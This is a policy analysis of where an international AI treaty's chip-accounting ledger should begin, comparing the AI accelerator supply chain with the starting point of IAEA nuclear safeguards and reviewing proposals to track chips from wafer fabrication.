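# Where to start counting AI chips in the semiconductor supply chain

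## How an AI accelerator is made and what a starting point decides

Chip accountancy means keeping and checking a record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. Interest in it comes from proposals for an international treaty to limit the computing power available for AI. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips running together, so a limit on computing power is in practice a limit on chips. Governments that accept such a limit will want assurance that the others hold no unrecorded chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, seven include a registry of chip locations, and three include inspections of chip factories.

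Such a record needs a starting point, the production stage at which an item first becomes subject to full accounting. In nuclear safeguards, it falls partway between the mine and the reactor. Nobody has settled on one for AI chips yet, and the choice depends a good deal on how the chips are made. An AI chip starts as a pattern on a disc of silicon and ends up in a data center rack several months and several factories later. Along the way it changes physical form more than once and usually passes from company to company.

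### From design file to rack

Companies that sell AI chips seldom manufacture them. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, excluding the chips that Google rents to customers rather than sells. Nvidia designs its chips, which takes a year or longer, and then sends files describing the physical layout to a foundry, a company that makes wafers to other companies' designs. A mask maker uses those files to produce photomasks. Ultraviolet light shines through the masks, much as it would through a stencil, and prints the circuit one layer at a time. Each set of masks serves a single design, so it is the earliest object in the supply chain that is specific to one chip.

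The foundry prints the pattern onto a wafer, a polished silicon disc that measures 300 mm across for advanced chips. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it through a mask, etch away the unprotected material and repeat with the next layer. After hundreds of steps, the transistors and the metal wiring above them are complete. The wafer stays whole throughout, so dozens of AI chips are made together and can't be counted as separate chips until it is cut.

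Either the foundry or a packaging house, a company that assembles and tests chips made by others (an OSAT), probes the wafer's circuits to find which ones work and saws the wafer into dies. A die is a single unpackaged rectangle of circuitry. Some dies always fail. *Methodology*, the technical notes to a chip component dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 15 to 50 percent typically fail at the most advanced processes. A working die can't be used in a computer until it goes through assembly and test, the second half of manufacturing, which Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* explains for a general audience.

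Meanwhile, other factories make the memory. AI work moves so much data that the logic die, which does the arithmetic, would sit idle if it relied on an ordinary computer's memory, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes how HBM is made. The memory maker fabricates dies of DRAM, the standard kind of working memory, on separate wafers. It etches vertical channels through the silicon, fills them with copper, thins the dies, and bonds eight or twelve of them into a stack. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator released in 2024, uses six stacks of eight layers, or 48 memory dies for one logic die. The memory dies come from a different production line and a different company than the logic die.

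Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon containing the wires that connect them, so that they work as a single device. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, calls its version Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS, and Epoch AI describes it as the method for virtually all high-end AI accelerators. Making an interposer resembles ordinary wafer fabrication, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The packaging plant sets the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer, then fixes the assembly to a substrate whose contacts fit a circuit board. Several packages share one interposer wafer, so analysts quote packaging capacity in wafers per month. Because "wafer" can mean a logic, memory or interposer wafer, a treaty based on wafer counts would have to specify which kind.

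The accelerator is the finished package of logic dies and memory that leaves the packaging line. Most writers call it an AI chip, though Grunewald and Phenicie use "accelerator" for the device one step later. The package goes through final testing, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. A manufacturer then mounts it on a circuit board with its power supply parts. A server maker puts several boards into one machine with ordinary processors and network connections, and the servers go into racks. A common AI server holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 of them across a full rack, so for some products the rack is the natural unit of sale.

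Turning a finished wafer into a shipped accelerator takes about three months. Epoch AI assumes one to four weeks for wafer testing and cutting, then roughly eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and final test. The memory must arrive before packaging starts, because the packaging plant joins it with the logic dies. Logic and memory are made separately until then, so a count of either gives no information about the other. A ledger can start with logic, with memory, at packaging, or at a later stage.

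### The items and the firms that make them

The table lists what an inspector could count at each stage. Foundry shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), HBM shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and packaging house shares from Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a handbook by Taiwan's representative to Singapore. The last column reflects general trade practice and is not based on any law.

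| Stage | Item to count | Leading firms, with home country and share | Own serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask making | Set of masks for one design | Foundries and specialist mask shops | Yes, for factory use |
| Wafer fabrication | Logic wafer | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Yes, the foundry's wafer number |
| Wafer test and cutting | Die | Foundries, and packaging houses: ASE (Taiwan) 44.6%, Amkor (United States) 15.2%, JCET (China) 12.0% of the top ten's revenue, 2024 | Seldom a visible one; some designs store an identity electronically |
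| Memory production | HBM stack | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (United States) 18%, second quarter of 2026 | Electronic, inside the stack |
| Advanced packaging and final test | Accelerator | TSMC (Taiwan) for nearly all high-end accelerators | Usually |
| Board assembly | Board or module | Contract manufacturers working for the chip designer | Yes |
| Server and rack assembly | Server or rack | Many, among them Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (United States) | Yes |

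Some of these figures understate how narrow the chain is for AI. The foundry shares cover every kind of chip, but at the leading edge, where AI logic is made, IFP puts TSMC at almost 90 percent of world capacity. The packaging figures also cover every kind of chip, are older, and leave out TSMC's in-house packaging, which matters most here. They do show where a substitute might be found. By Tung's figures, Chinese firms took 28.5 percent of the top ten packaging houses' revenue in 2024, up from 25.9 percent a year before. A firm's home country also doesn't always show where the work is done. Amkor has its headquarters in the United States, but much of the world's packaging takes place in Asia, whoever owns the plant.

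The main HBM makers stay the same, but their market shares change quickly. SK Hynix had 64 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung had 15 percent, according to the Counterpoint Research series. A year later Samsung had more than doubled its share. Part of the reason, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), is that Samsung was the first to pass customer certification for HBM4, the newest generation, while SK Hynix ran into technical delays. These shifts matter little for a ledger as long as the same three companies make nearly all HBM. A new supplier would matter more, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) identifies the Chinese memory company Changxin as the leader of China's effort to develop HBM.

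Foundries number their wafers to track which wafer is in which machine in their automated factories, and makers of boards and servers number their products for warranty and repair. The die, which is about the size of a large postage stamp, usually has no number that can be read by eye. To follow a chip from the foundry to the data center, an accountant has to identify the die by its wafer's number and its position on the wafer, then match it to the number of the finished package. In many cases the companies have the data to do this, but they might not share it.

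### What changes with the starting point

A ledger of AI chips could start at one of four points. It could record each logic wafer when a foundry completes it, each accelerator when packaging joins its logic and memory, each stack of high-bandwidth memory when the memory maker finishes it, or each accelerator when it is built into a server or installed in a data center.

The starting point determines which items are recorded, who must report them, and which plants inspectors visit. A wafer ledger would need the cooperation of TSMC and a few other foundries, and an HBM ledger would need that of three companies, whereas a ledger of installed servers would depend on every firm that assembles or operates them. The location of the plants determines which governments have to let inspectors in. Inspecting wafers and CoWoS packaging would put much of the work in Taiwan, inspecting HBM would shift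 it to South Korea, and inspecting servers would spread it over every country with sizeable data centers. Items at earlier stages might be exempt or come under light reporting, meaning declarations of production, exports or imports without full accounting or routine inspection.

An escape is anything that comes before the starting point and could still serve the forbidden purpose. Diversion, by contrast, means moving an item away from its declared place or use. Suppose a packaging plant receives 500 tested dies and somebody takes 50 of them from the storeroom. If the ledger began at the wafer, the plant must account for 500 dies but can show only 450 that it packaged, scrapped or still holds, so an inspector has a discrepancy to pursue. If the ledger begins at packaging, the first entries appear when the remaining 450 dies go onto the line, and an inspector finds nothing wrong because the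 missing dies were never recorded.

Koopmanschap and Barten in effect accept this argument for starting early. The regime they regard as technically sufficient tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and they expect it to work because so few companies operate at each stage. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, however, and sets aside commercial and legal friction, which is the drawback of starting early.

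Most advanced wafers never become AI accelerators. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers worldwide at the two leading process generations, known as 3 and 5 nanometer. The four largest American designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used roughly 10 percent of TSMC's share of that output. Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometer wafers than the four of them together. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which assumes different production times, gives about 12 percent. On either figure, a ledger of every leading-edge wafer would consist mainly of phone and computer processors, and companies that don't make AI accelerators would have to open their production records to a treaty body.

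A treaty could exempt phone chips by covering only wafers that bear an accelerator design. Fewer wafers would need to be recorded, but the checking would not fall by as much, because inspectors would need a way to confirm that the exempt wafers really are phone chips. US export rules avoid this problem for finished chips by judging them on measured performance, and they cover memory and packaging equipment through separate controls.

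In packaging and memory the proportions are reversed. The same four designers took about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90 percent of the HBM market by value. Other companies also design AI accelerators, and some of them must be buying part of the rest. The share of entries a treaty does not need is therefore below 13 percent for packaging and 10 percent for memory, though nobody outside the industry can say by how much.

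A ledger that starts even later includes almost nothing irrelevant, but it misses more of the stock. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 showed $8.8 billion of part-made products and $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of the company's inventory to data-center processors. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025. A ledger that began at the data center would have missed all of this inventory. One that began at packaging would have included the H200s and, if it recorded chips when they entered the packaging line, about 70 percent of the part-made chips. The rest were logic dies waiting for memory.

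These shares change over time. The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent. Their share of CoWoS capacity reached 99 percent in early 2025, then fell to between 83 and 86 percent as TSMC expanded its plants. The largest shift may come in logic, where starting the count early has looked so wasteful. IFP reports an industry estimate that AI will take roughly 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. If that forecast holds, a wafer ledger covering only the 3-nanometer lines would soon contain mostly AI chips, but it would miss the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which TSMC makes on an older process.

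## Where nuclear accounting begins and why the line has moved

Uranium passes through several plants and chemical forms before anyone can use it in a weapon, and most of it never ends up in one. When the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, governments had to decide where along that route to begin counting it. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons had promised to accept safeguards, the records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

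Earlier safeguards needed no starting point because they covered listed items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel. The NPT covered all the nuclear material in a country, most of it moving from plant to plant. According to Bytchkov and Carlson's (2024) study of safeguards culture for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the drafters of the new rules therefore had to name the stage at which each procedure would begin, and they coined the term "starting point of safeguards." The drafters were a committee of IAEA member states. The agency published their text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency's governing board asked that every agreement under the treaty be based on this text. The starting point is in paragraphs 33 and 34.

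### From ore to hexafluoride

Most uranium ore contains less than one percent uranium. A mill near the mine crushes the ore, dissolves the uranium out with acid or alkali, and dries the result into a powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. Under paragraph 33, safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. A country that mines and mills ore and keeps the concentrate at home therefore does not have to report it to the IAEA under the basic agreement.

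Reporting begins when concentrate crosses a border. Under paragraph 34(a), a country that exports it to a state without nuclear weapons, directly or through a third country, must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination. Paragraph 34(b) places a similar duty on importers. Both paragraphs exempt trade for specifically non-nuclear purposes, such as ceramics or alloys. The duty to report depends on purpose rather than concentration, so a shipment of phosphate or mineral sand with only traces of uranium is reportable if the buyer wants it for the uranium.

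A refinery then dissolves the concentrate in nitric acid and washes the solution with a solvent that picks up the uranium and leaves most of the impurities behind. Even small amounts of impurities such as boron can spoil reactor fuel by absorbing neutrons. The product is a solution of pure uranyl nitrate. Further steps turn it into uranium dioxide, which fuel makers press into pellets, or uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas with gentle heating. Enrichment plants need the gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the natural 0.7 percent to a few percent for most power reactors, or to about 90 percent for weapons.

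Full procedures start somewhere along this last stretch. Paragraph 34(c) applies them to any nuclear material whose "composition" (chemical form) and "purity" make it suitable for making into fuel or enriching, from the moment it leaves "the plant or the process stage" that produced it. Material at this stage or any later one also comes under full procedures on import, so a country can't avoid them by buying hexafluoride instead of making it. Material that hasn't reached this stage is called pre-34(c) material.

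| Stage | Form of the uranium | Basic agreement | Added by the Additional Protocol, where in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Ore | Outside safeguards (33) | Location, operating status, capacity and output |
| Mill | Concentrate | Reports of exports and imports for nuclear purposes (34(a), 34(b)) | The same facts about the mill, and stocks and non-nuclear trade above set amounts |
| Refinery, after purification | Pure uranyl nitrate | Full procedures since a new IAEA reading of 2003 (34(c)) | Nothing needed for material already under full procedures |
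| Conversion plant, output | Uranium dioxide or hexafluoride | Full procedures on every reading (34(c)) | Nothing needed for material already under full procedures |

Past the line, the IAEA and the country divide each plant into material balance areas. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock inspectors find at the end of the period. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain it. They also make routine visits and use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved between visits. The same subtraction would reveal the missing dies in the packaging plant example.

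Concentrate has no balance areas or fixed measuring points. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the IAEA therefore cannot conclude that the books agree with the stock, as it does for hexafluoride. The agency still uses information about concentrate to look for signs of hidden activity. The promise not to make weapons also covers concentrate in full, since the NPT applies to all source material, the treaty's term for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. The starting point limits the accounting without narrowing the prohibition. A chip treaty could likewise forbid the misuse of unfinished dies without recording every one.

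### Why the negotiators left the mines out

The IAEA's planning figures treat 10 tonnes of natural uranium as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1/400 of that weight. At an ore grade of 0.1 percent, 10 tonnes of uranium comes from about 10,000 tonnes of rock. World mines have lately produced something like 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes of uranium a year, so a one percent error in mine records would be 500 tonnes or more, enough for at least fifty bombs by the IAEA's figure.

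Nearly the same amount of uranium later passes through the conversion plants, so tonnage alone is a weaker reason to delay accounting until then than it seems. Stronger reasons are that there are fewer sites to inspect and that purified uranium is far easier to sample than rock. Concentrate is also less useful to a thief or a government, because an enrichment plant can't use it until somebody refines and converts it.

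Australia, which had large uranium deposits and had not yet ratified the NPT, argued along these lines. *Submission from Corkery to McMahon* (Corkery, 1970), a memorandum from a senior diplomat to the foreign minister, recommended that safeguards concentrate on materials and plants from which secret bomb-making "would otherwise be a credible operation". Corkery expected the United States and the Soviet Union to object, because both wanted to carry the IAEA's existing, wider system into the new treaty. He hoped for support from other countries close to being able to build a bomb, which had their own reasons to prefer a narrow system.

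The delegation's instructions in June, the Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), were blunter and ruled out safeguards on ores, minerals, mines and anything to do with extracting or concentrating nuclear materials. Cost was part of the case. The Australian Government's *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), sent five days after the committee first met, predicted that following all nuclear material everywhere could become extremely expensive and probably inefficient within twenty years.

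The other reason was commercial. Australia had set up a uranium mine and treatment plant with public money in 1952 to supply a joint British and American buying agency, according to notes by the Prime Minister's Department. Canada, another large producer, had argued that a reactor is as essential to making bomb material as the uranium that goes into it, so it would be unfair for producers of source material alone to carry the burden and the possible loss of trade. The Canadian paper making this argument is held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A record in the same archive shows that Western countries discussed leaving thorium out until it came into general atomic use, partly because some of it was already an ordinary commodity and partly because dropping it would look like a concession to other countries.

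Over the committee's 82 sessions, Australia got its way on mines but failed to win an exemption for uranium below some enrichment level, which the brief had left as "X percent" for the experts to fill in. Low-enriched uranium is under full accounting today. In *Safeguards*, a collection of short pieces by five of the negotiators, Ungerer (1971) listed the exemption for countries that only produce uranium and thorium minerals among the advantages that developing countries had won. Ungerer was West Germany's representative in Vienna and had no mines to protect, so he is a fairly good witness that the exemption was a bargain as well as a technical judgment.

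The general idea behind Corkery's submission also went into the text. The copy of INFCIRC/153 kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes a rule that inspectors should concentrate on the stages involving material from which weapons "could readily be made" and do as little as possible elsewhere. Australia's own agreement with the IAEA has the same rule, provided that doing less at the early stages does not hamper the rest of the inspections. The line therefore had a stated principle behind it, which is easier to argue about than a list of exempt plants, and this mattered thirty years later.

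### Two moves upstream

For decades the IAEA took the line to be the output of conversion plants, which in practice meant hexafluoride. Everything before that counted as pre-34(c) material, even if a refinery had already purified it. According to a March 2015 analysis on the website of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the agency's secretariat moved the starting point to purified uranyl nitrate in 2003, in an internal document called Policy Paper 18. The new reading affected countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement the IAEA has offered since 1997.

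The wording of 34(c) allowed the line to move earlier, because "the plant or the process stage" can mean either the factory gate or a step inside the factory. Pure uranyl nitrate is a few routine steps from either fuel or hexafluoride, so a country that wanted to cheat could remove it partway through the plant, before the old line, and finish the conversion elsewhere.

In Canada, the change affected Cameco's refinery at Blind River, Ontario, which takes in concentrate from many mines and sends a purified oxide to another plant for conversion. Under the old reading, accounting began downstream of the whole site. After 2003 it began where workers load drums of concentrate onto the production line, and IAEA safeguards applied to Blind River for the first time. The count probably begins there, a little earlier than the nitrate itself, because operators can weigh the input, which makes it a convenient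 place to open a balance. Tens of thousands of drums in the yard stayed outside the accounting, so the same yellowcake was pre-34(c) material in storage and accountable material a short distance away on the production line.

Policy Paper 21 was a larger step. The Stimson analysis describes it as a clarification of which concentrates and uranium-bearing solutions are pure enough for fuel fabrication without further processing at a conversion plant. Some suppliers had begun to advertise their product as meeting that standard. If the claim is true, the concentrate leaving the mill meets the purity test, and full accounting could start there. Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan would have to report on mills as they report on refineries, and the IAEA would have to pay for mill inspectors out of a limited budget.

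The paper was still under discussion in March 2015, and descriptions published since then don't suggest that it has changed much at ordinary mills. The entry on the starting point in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) restates paragraphs 33 and 34 and mentions neither policy paper. In March 2024, Bytchkov and Carlson still used yellowcake as their example of material that has not reached the line, and they placed the change of status at conversion facilities. These descriptions are weak evidence about any single mill, because the detailed arrangements for each plant are normally confidential. A mill with an unusually pure product could be under full accounting without much public notice.

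Mining states objected to how the change was made as well as to the change itself. They had negotiated an exemption in 1970, and the IAEA secretariat seemed to be withdrawing it through an internal paper, without a vote or an amendment. According to the Stimson analysis, the IAEA replied that policy papers are internal documents and within its legal powers.

On the text alone, the IAEA has the stronger argument, at least for Policy Paper 21. The test in paragraph 34(c) depends on what the material is suitable for, so nobody needs to amend it when mills start to make purer concentrate. Paragraph 33 exempts material "in mining or ore processing activities", but a drum of concentrate that has left the mill is arguably no longer part of those activities. The history, however, favors the miners. Ungerer wrote in 1971 that countries producing only minerals would be exempt, and nobody seems to have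 corrected him. But Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese participant writing in the same collection, conceded that delegates had not always shared the same understanding of what they had agreed to, and that much interpretation would be left to the later arrangements with each country.

Those arrangements soften the dispute in practice. Routine inspection at a plant requires a document negotiated between the country and the IAEA, so the secretariat can't start routine inspections at a mill unilaterally. It can, however, tell the country that the agreement obliges it to negotiate such a document.

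### Light reporting and the first inventory

The IAEA also moved upstream with countries' express consent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a weapons program that regular safeguards had missed, and the agency began looking for ways to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1993 it invited states to report voluntarily nuclear material that no agreement required them to declare. The 1997 Model Additional Protocol made much of this reporting mandatory for countries that sign it.

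Euratom's *Additional Protocol* (1999), the version for the European Union's members without nuclear weapons, requires only light reporting on mines and pre-34(c) material. Article 2(a)(v) covers the location, operating status, annual capacity and annual output of mines and concentration plants, though the output of an individual mine is due only if the IAEA asks for it. Article 2(a)(vi) requires the quantity, chemical composition and use of pre-34(c) material at each location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. Smaller stores of over one tonne are reported only as a combined total, and only if that total passes the same thresholds. Large exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes, which 34(a) and 34(b) leave out, must also be reported. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates every May. Both articles state that they do not require detailed nuclear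 material accountancy.

The IAEA is not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically" verify these declarations, but it can selectively send inspectors to a mine or storage site, usually with 24 hours' notice, to count items, take samples and read the records. This light reporting shows the agency where the sites are, but it does not produce a material balance in which the quantities have to add up.

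The 10-tonne threshold is the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb. A country with an Additional Protocol can lawfully hold nearly that much concentrate in total at home without listing it. This gap is tolerable on the assumption that the country would still have to refine, convert and enrich the uranium, and that inspectors would catch it at one of those steps. Without the protocol, there is no limit on how much concentrate a country can leave unlisted, as long as it never crosses a border. The glossary's definition of "undeclared nuclear material" depends on what a country has a duty to declare, so a hidden stockpile of home-produced yellowcake counts as undeclared in a country with the protocol but not in a neighbor without one.

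Exporters have added further conditions. The Parliament of Australia's *Safeguards Policy* records that Australia, which had kept mines out of the treaty system, adopted a policy requiring all its uranium exports to be under IAEA safeguards as soon as they left Australian ownership. Because full procedures did not apply to concentrate, a seller could in effect comply by keeping ownership until conversion. States with nuclear weapons have accepted fewer obligations. Under the protocol published by the UK Government (2024), mines must be reported only if they produce for a country without nuclear weapons.

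A starting point on the production line also doesn't cover material that already exists when the rules take effect. INFCIRC/153 covers this material with an initial report, which lists all the nuclear material in the country that has passed the starting point. Inspectors check the report in ad hoc visits before routine inspections begin. Every later book figure is the initial report plus or minus the changes since, so any material left out of the report will be missing from all later accounts, and the books will still balance without it.

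Until 2005, countries with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that excused them from both the initial report and inspections. That year the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness in the system, and the revised protocol requires the report. Even when the report is required, it does not cover concentrate. A country reports its concentrate in the stock declaration under the Additional Protocol, if it has one.

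### What escaped, and how it came to light

The Stimson analysis cites, as one reason for moving the line, that a number of proliferators got uranium from ore or yellowcake through loopholes, but it does not name them. Iraq fits the description best. It recovered uranium from phosphate rock at a fertilizer complex at Al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and processed the concentrate at an undeclared conversion plant near Mosul. Iraq did not have to declare the milling because it took place inside the country, but it was required to declare the conversion and concealed it. The IAEA's annual safeguards statement for 1991, which Bytchkov and Carlson quote, found that Iraq had failed to declare certain nuclear activities and to place all relevant material under safeguards. The concealment ended because Iraq lost a war and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than INFCIRC/153 does. The accounting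 system probably played no part in the discovery.

If accounting had started at an earlier stage of the fuel cycle, the IAEA would have known that a phosphate plant in Iraq was producing tonnes of uranium concentrate with no reactor program to use it, and could have asked where the concentrate went.

Iran's best-documented omission broke an adequate rule, though people often cite it as a problem with where accounting starts. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China, and the IAEA learned of it only in 2003, when Iran acknowledged the import after questions about its enrichment program. More than half was hexafluoride, and the rest was dioxide and tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound. All of it was already at or past the starting point, so Iran had a duty to report it on arrival, and no other starting point would have prevented the omission. An exporter's report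 might have exposed the shipment, but China did not join the NPT until 1992.

A second finding in Iran shows how the access rights can help uncover undeclared nuclear material. In early 2019, inspectors took environmental samples at a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district that Israel's prime minister had publicly called a secret nuclear store a few months earlier. Laboratories found particles of industrially processed natural uranium. Iran had declared no nuclear material there, and the IAEA did not find its explanations technically credible. The inspectors got in through the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. They relied on a tip and environmental samples because they had no accounting entry to work from.

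In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums of uranium concentrate, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, were missing from the site where Libya had declared them. The site was outside the government's control, and the agency had postponed a visit planned for 2022 because of the risk of fighting. Within days, forces in eastern Libya announced that they had found the drums nearby. The danger was small, because the drums held a quarter of the planning figure for one bomb and Libya had no working plant to convert the concentrate. But nobody could say when the drums had been moved. Uranium hexafluoride would have been under seal and regular inspection, which would have left a much shorter period in which it could have been moved unnoticed. The declaration still helped, because without it the inspectors would have had no reason to think any drums were missing.

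Hidden plants and false declarations explain more of this record than where the line was drawn does. Only Iraq clearly used the exemption, and even its plan depended on a secret conversion plant.

### Usable for the next decisive step

In general terms, paragraph 34(c) starts full accounting where an item becomes usable for the next decisive step toward the forbidden purpose. For uranium that step is enrichment, or irradiation in a reactor to make plutonium, so full accounting covers hexafluoride but not ore. This rule is the part of the nuclear system most likely to transfer to chips, because it does not depend on uranium. It also adjusts to technology, as happened when mills began to sell purer concentrate. But the argument over Policy Paper 21 shows that a functional test invites a dispute every time somebody improves a process, so a treaty should settle in advance who decides.

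The test also relies on the unstated assumption that a country can't easily bring uncounted material up to the line in secret. But conversion is fairly ordinary industrial chemistry, and Iraq managed it. For chips, the equivalent question is whether a tested die counts as usable before it is packaged, or only the finished package does. The answer depends on who could do the packaging in secret.

Some of the reasons for starting nuclear accounting late apply poorly to chips. Uranium is most dispersed at the start of its supply chain. More than a dozen countries mine it, and many others have phosphate rock that contains some. Full accounting at the mine would have required inspectors at many remote sites, watching material of little immediate use. AI chips are close to their most concentrated at the start, because advanced dies come from a handful of plants. Any government that wants to build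 such a plant has to buy specialized machines, which could also come under light reporting.

Inspectors could also count dies exactly, because dies are separate objects. Uranium is a bulk material, so its balance never closes exactly and inspectors must decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. But inspectors can identify hexafluoride from any sample, whereas they would need a die's design or a working test to tell whether it is for a data center or a phone. Foundries would complain, as miners did, about carrying a burden on behalf of everyone else, and with better reason, given how few of their advanced wafers become AI accelerators.

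## The case for starting at wafer fabrication

Several writers on AI treaties want the count to begin at the foundry that makes the logic die. They argue that few plants can make these dies, and that a government that wanted another would need years to build it and would struggle to hide the work. This is the reverse of the argument that kept uranium mines out of full safeguards. Recording chips when the foundry makes them also avoids having to search for them later.

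### Recorded at birth

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

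Article VI covers new chips, and its central rule is that "Monitoring of chip production will start with fabrication." The monitored activities are the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, testing, packaging, and assembly. The draft therefore starts separate counts for memory and logic, and a technical body run by the coalition would maintain both until the finished accelerators are in a declared facility.

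Other paragraphs of the article strengthen the rule. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body was satisfied, so a foundry that refused inspectors would lose that business. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but moving chip-making machines would need the consent of every member of the governing council, which at first would be the United States and China. The council could also cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

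A cap on AI chips works better when counting starts early. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months or more in the foundry, and turning it into a shipped accelerator takes about three more. Records of wafers entering production would therefore reveal a planned breach about half a year before the accelerators shipped.

An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), explains why inspectors should follow chips rather than look for the buildings that house them. In its example, a government breaks a treaty by splitting a training run across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, instead of putting 100,000 in one place. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so electricity use would not reveal the sites. Splitting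 the run might add about 30 percent to its cost, which a government could afford.

Their second argument is that inspecting data centers wastes effort, because more than 80 percent of the power data centers use goes to work other than AI. Some data centers also run classified government networks that no state will readily open to inspection. Their third argument is that fewer than 20 fabrication plants can make AI chips.

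Only the third argument supports starting at the foundry. The first two are reasons to track chips instead of data centers, and they would apply equally well to a ledger that started at packaging. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking from fabrication "if this remains a tight bottleneck", so the case depends on how few plants there are and how long that lasts.

Estimates of the number of plants differ widely. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three support TSMC's 5-nanometer process, on which most AI chips were made when they wrote. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to dozens of highly advanced plants. The lower figure reflects where AI chips were made in 2025, while the higher one is closer to the number of plants that could make them. A treaty would need the higher figure, because if its ledger covered only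 today's AI plants, a cheater could use another. Even dozens of plants would be far fewer than the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors.

Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each method is. They see no technological obstacle to watching for new plant construction or confirming that a plant has shut down. Inspecting a running plant gets only a middle rating, meaning it needs significant effort before anyone could use it. One of the plans they describe avoids such inspections through a moratorium on new AI chips, which rival governments could check independently. The draft treaty keeps a production ban as a fallback but lets production continue because the chips have peaceful uses, so it requires the harder kind of inspection.

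Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes supply-chain monitoring to help solve a different problem, how to check what chips are doing. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in training, and developers would keep enough information about each run for inspectors to check the snapshots against it. A developer could avoid both measures by using chips that inspectors didn't know about. Shavit therefore adds a third measure, monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can amass a large untracked stock. Consumer devices stay outside the system. Because the ledger only has to rule out large hidden stocks, it can tolerate small errors.

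The foundry may already have most of the record such a ledger needs. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya points to the electronic chip ID, a standard identifier that manufacturers burn into each die, typically with tiny electrical fuses. Despite its title, the post claims only that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood". If it does, TSMC could publish a cryptographic commitment to the record, a short code computed from the whole list. The code would reveal nothing about the chips, but anyone who later saw the list could check that nobody had altered it. The code would not prove that the original list was complete, so inspectors would still have to check production.

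### From blank wafer to packaging house

Article VI leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. The most detailed public account of possible methods is in an appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker wanted to show that methods with nuclear precedents could verify a record of AI chips, not to recommend a policy. Adapting those methods to a foundry gives a six-step procedure.

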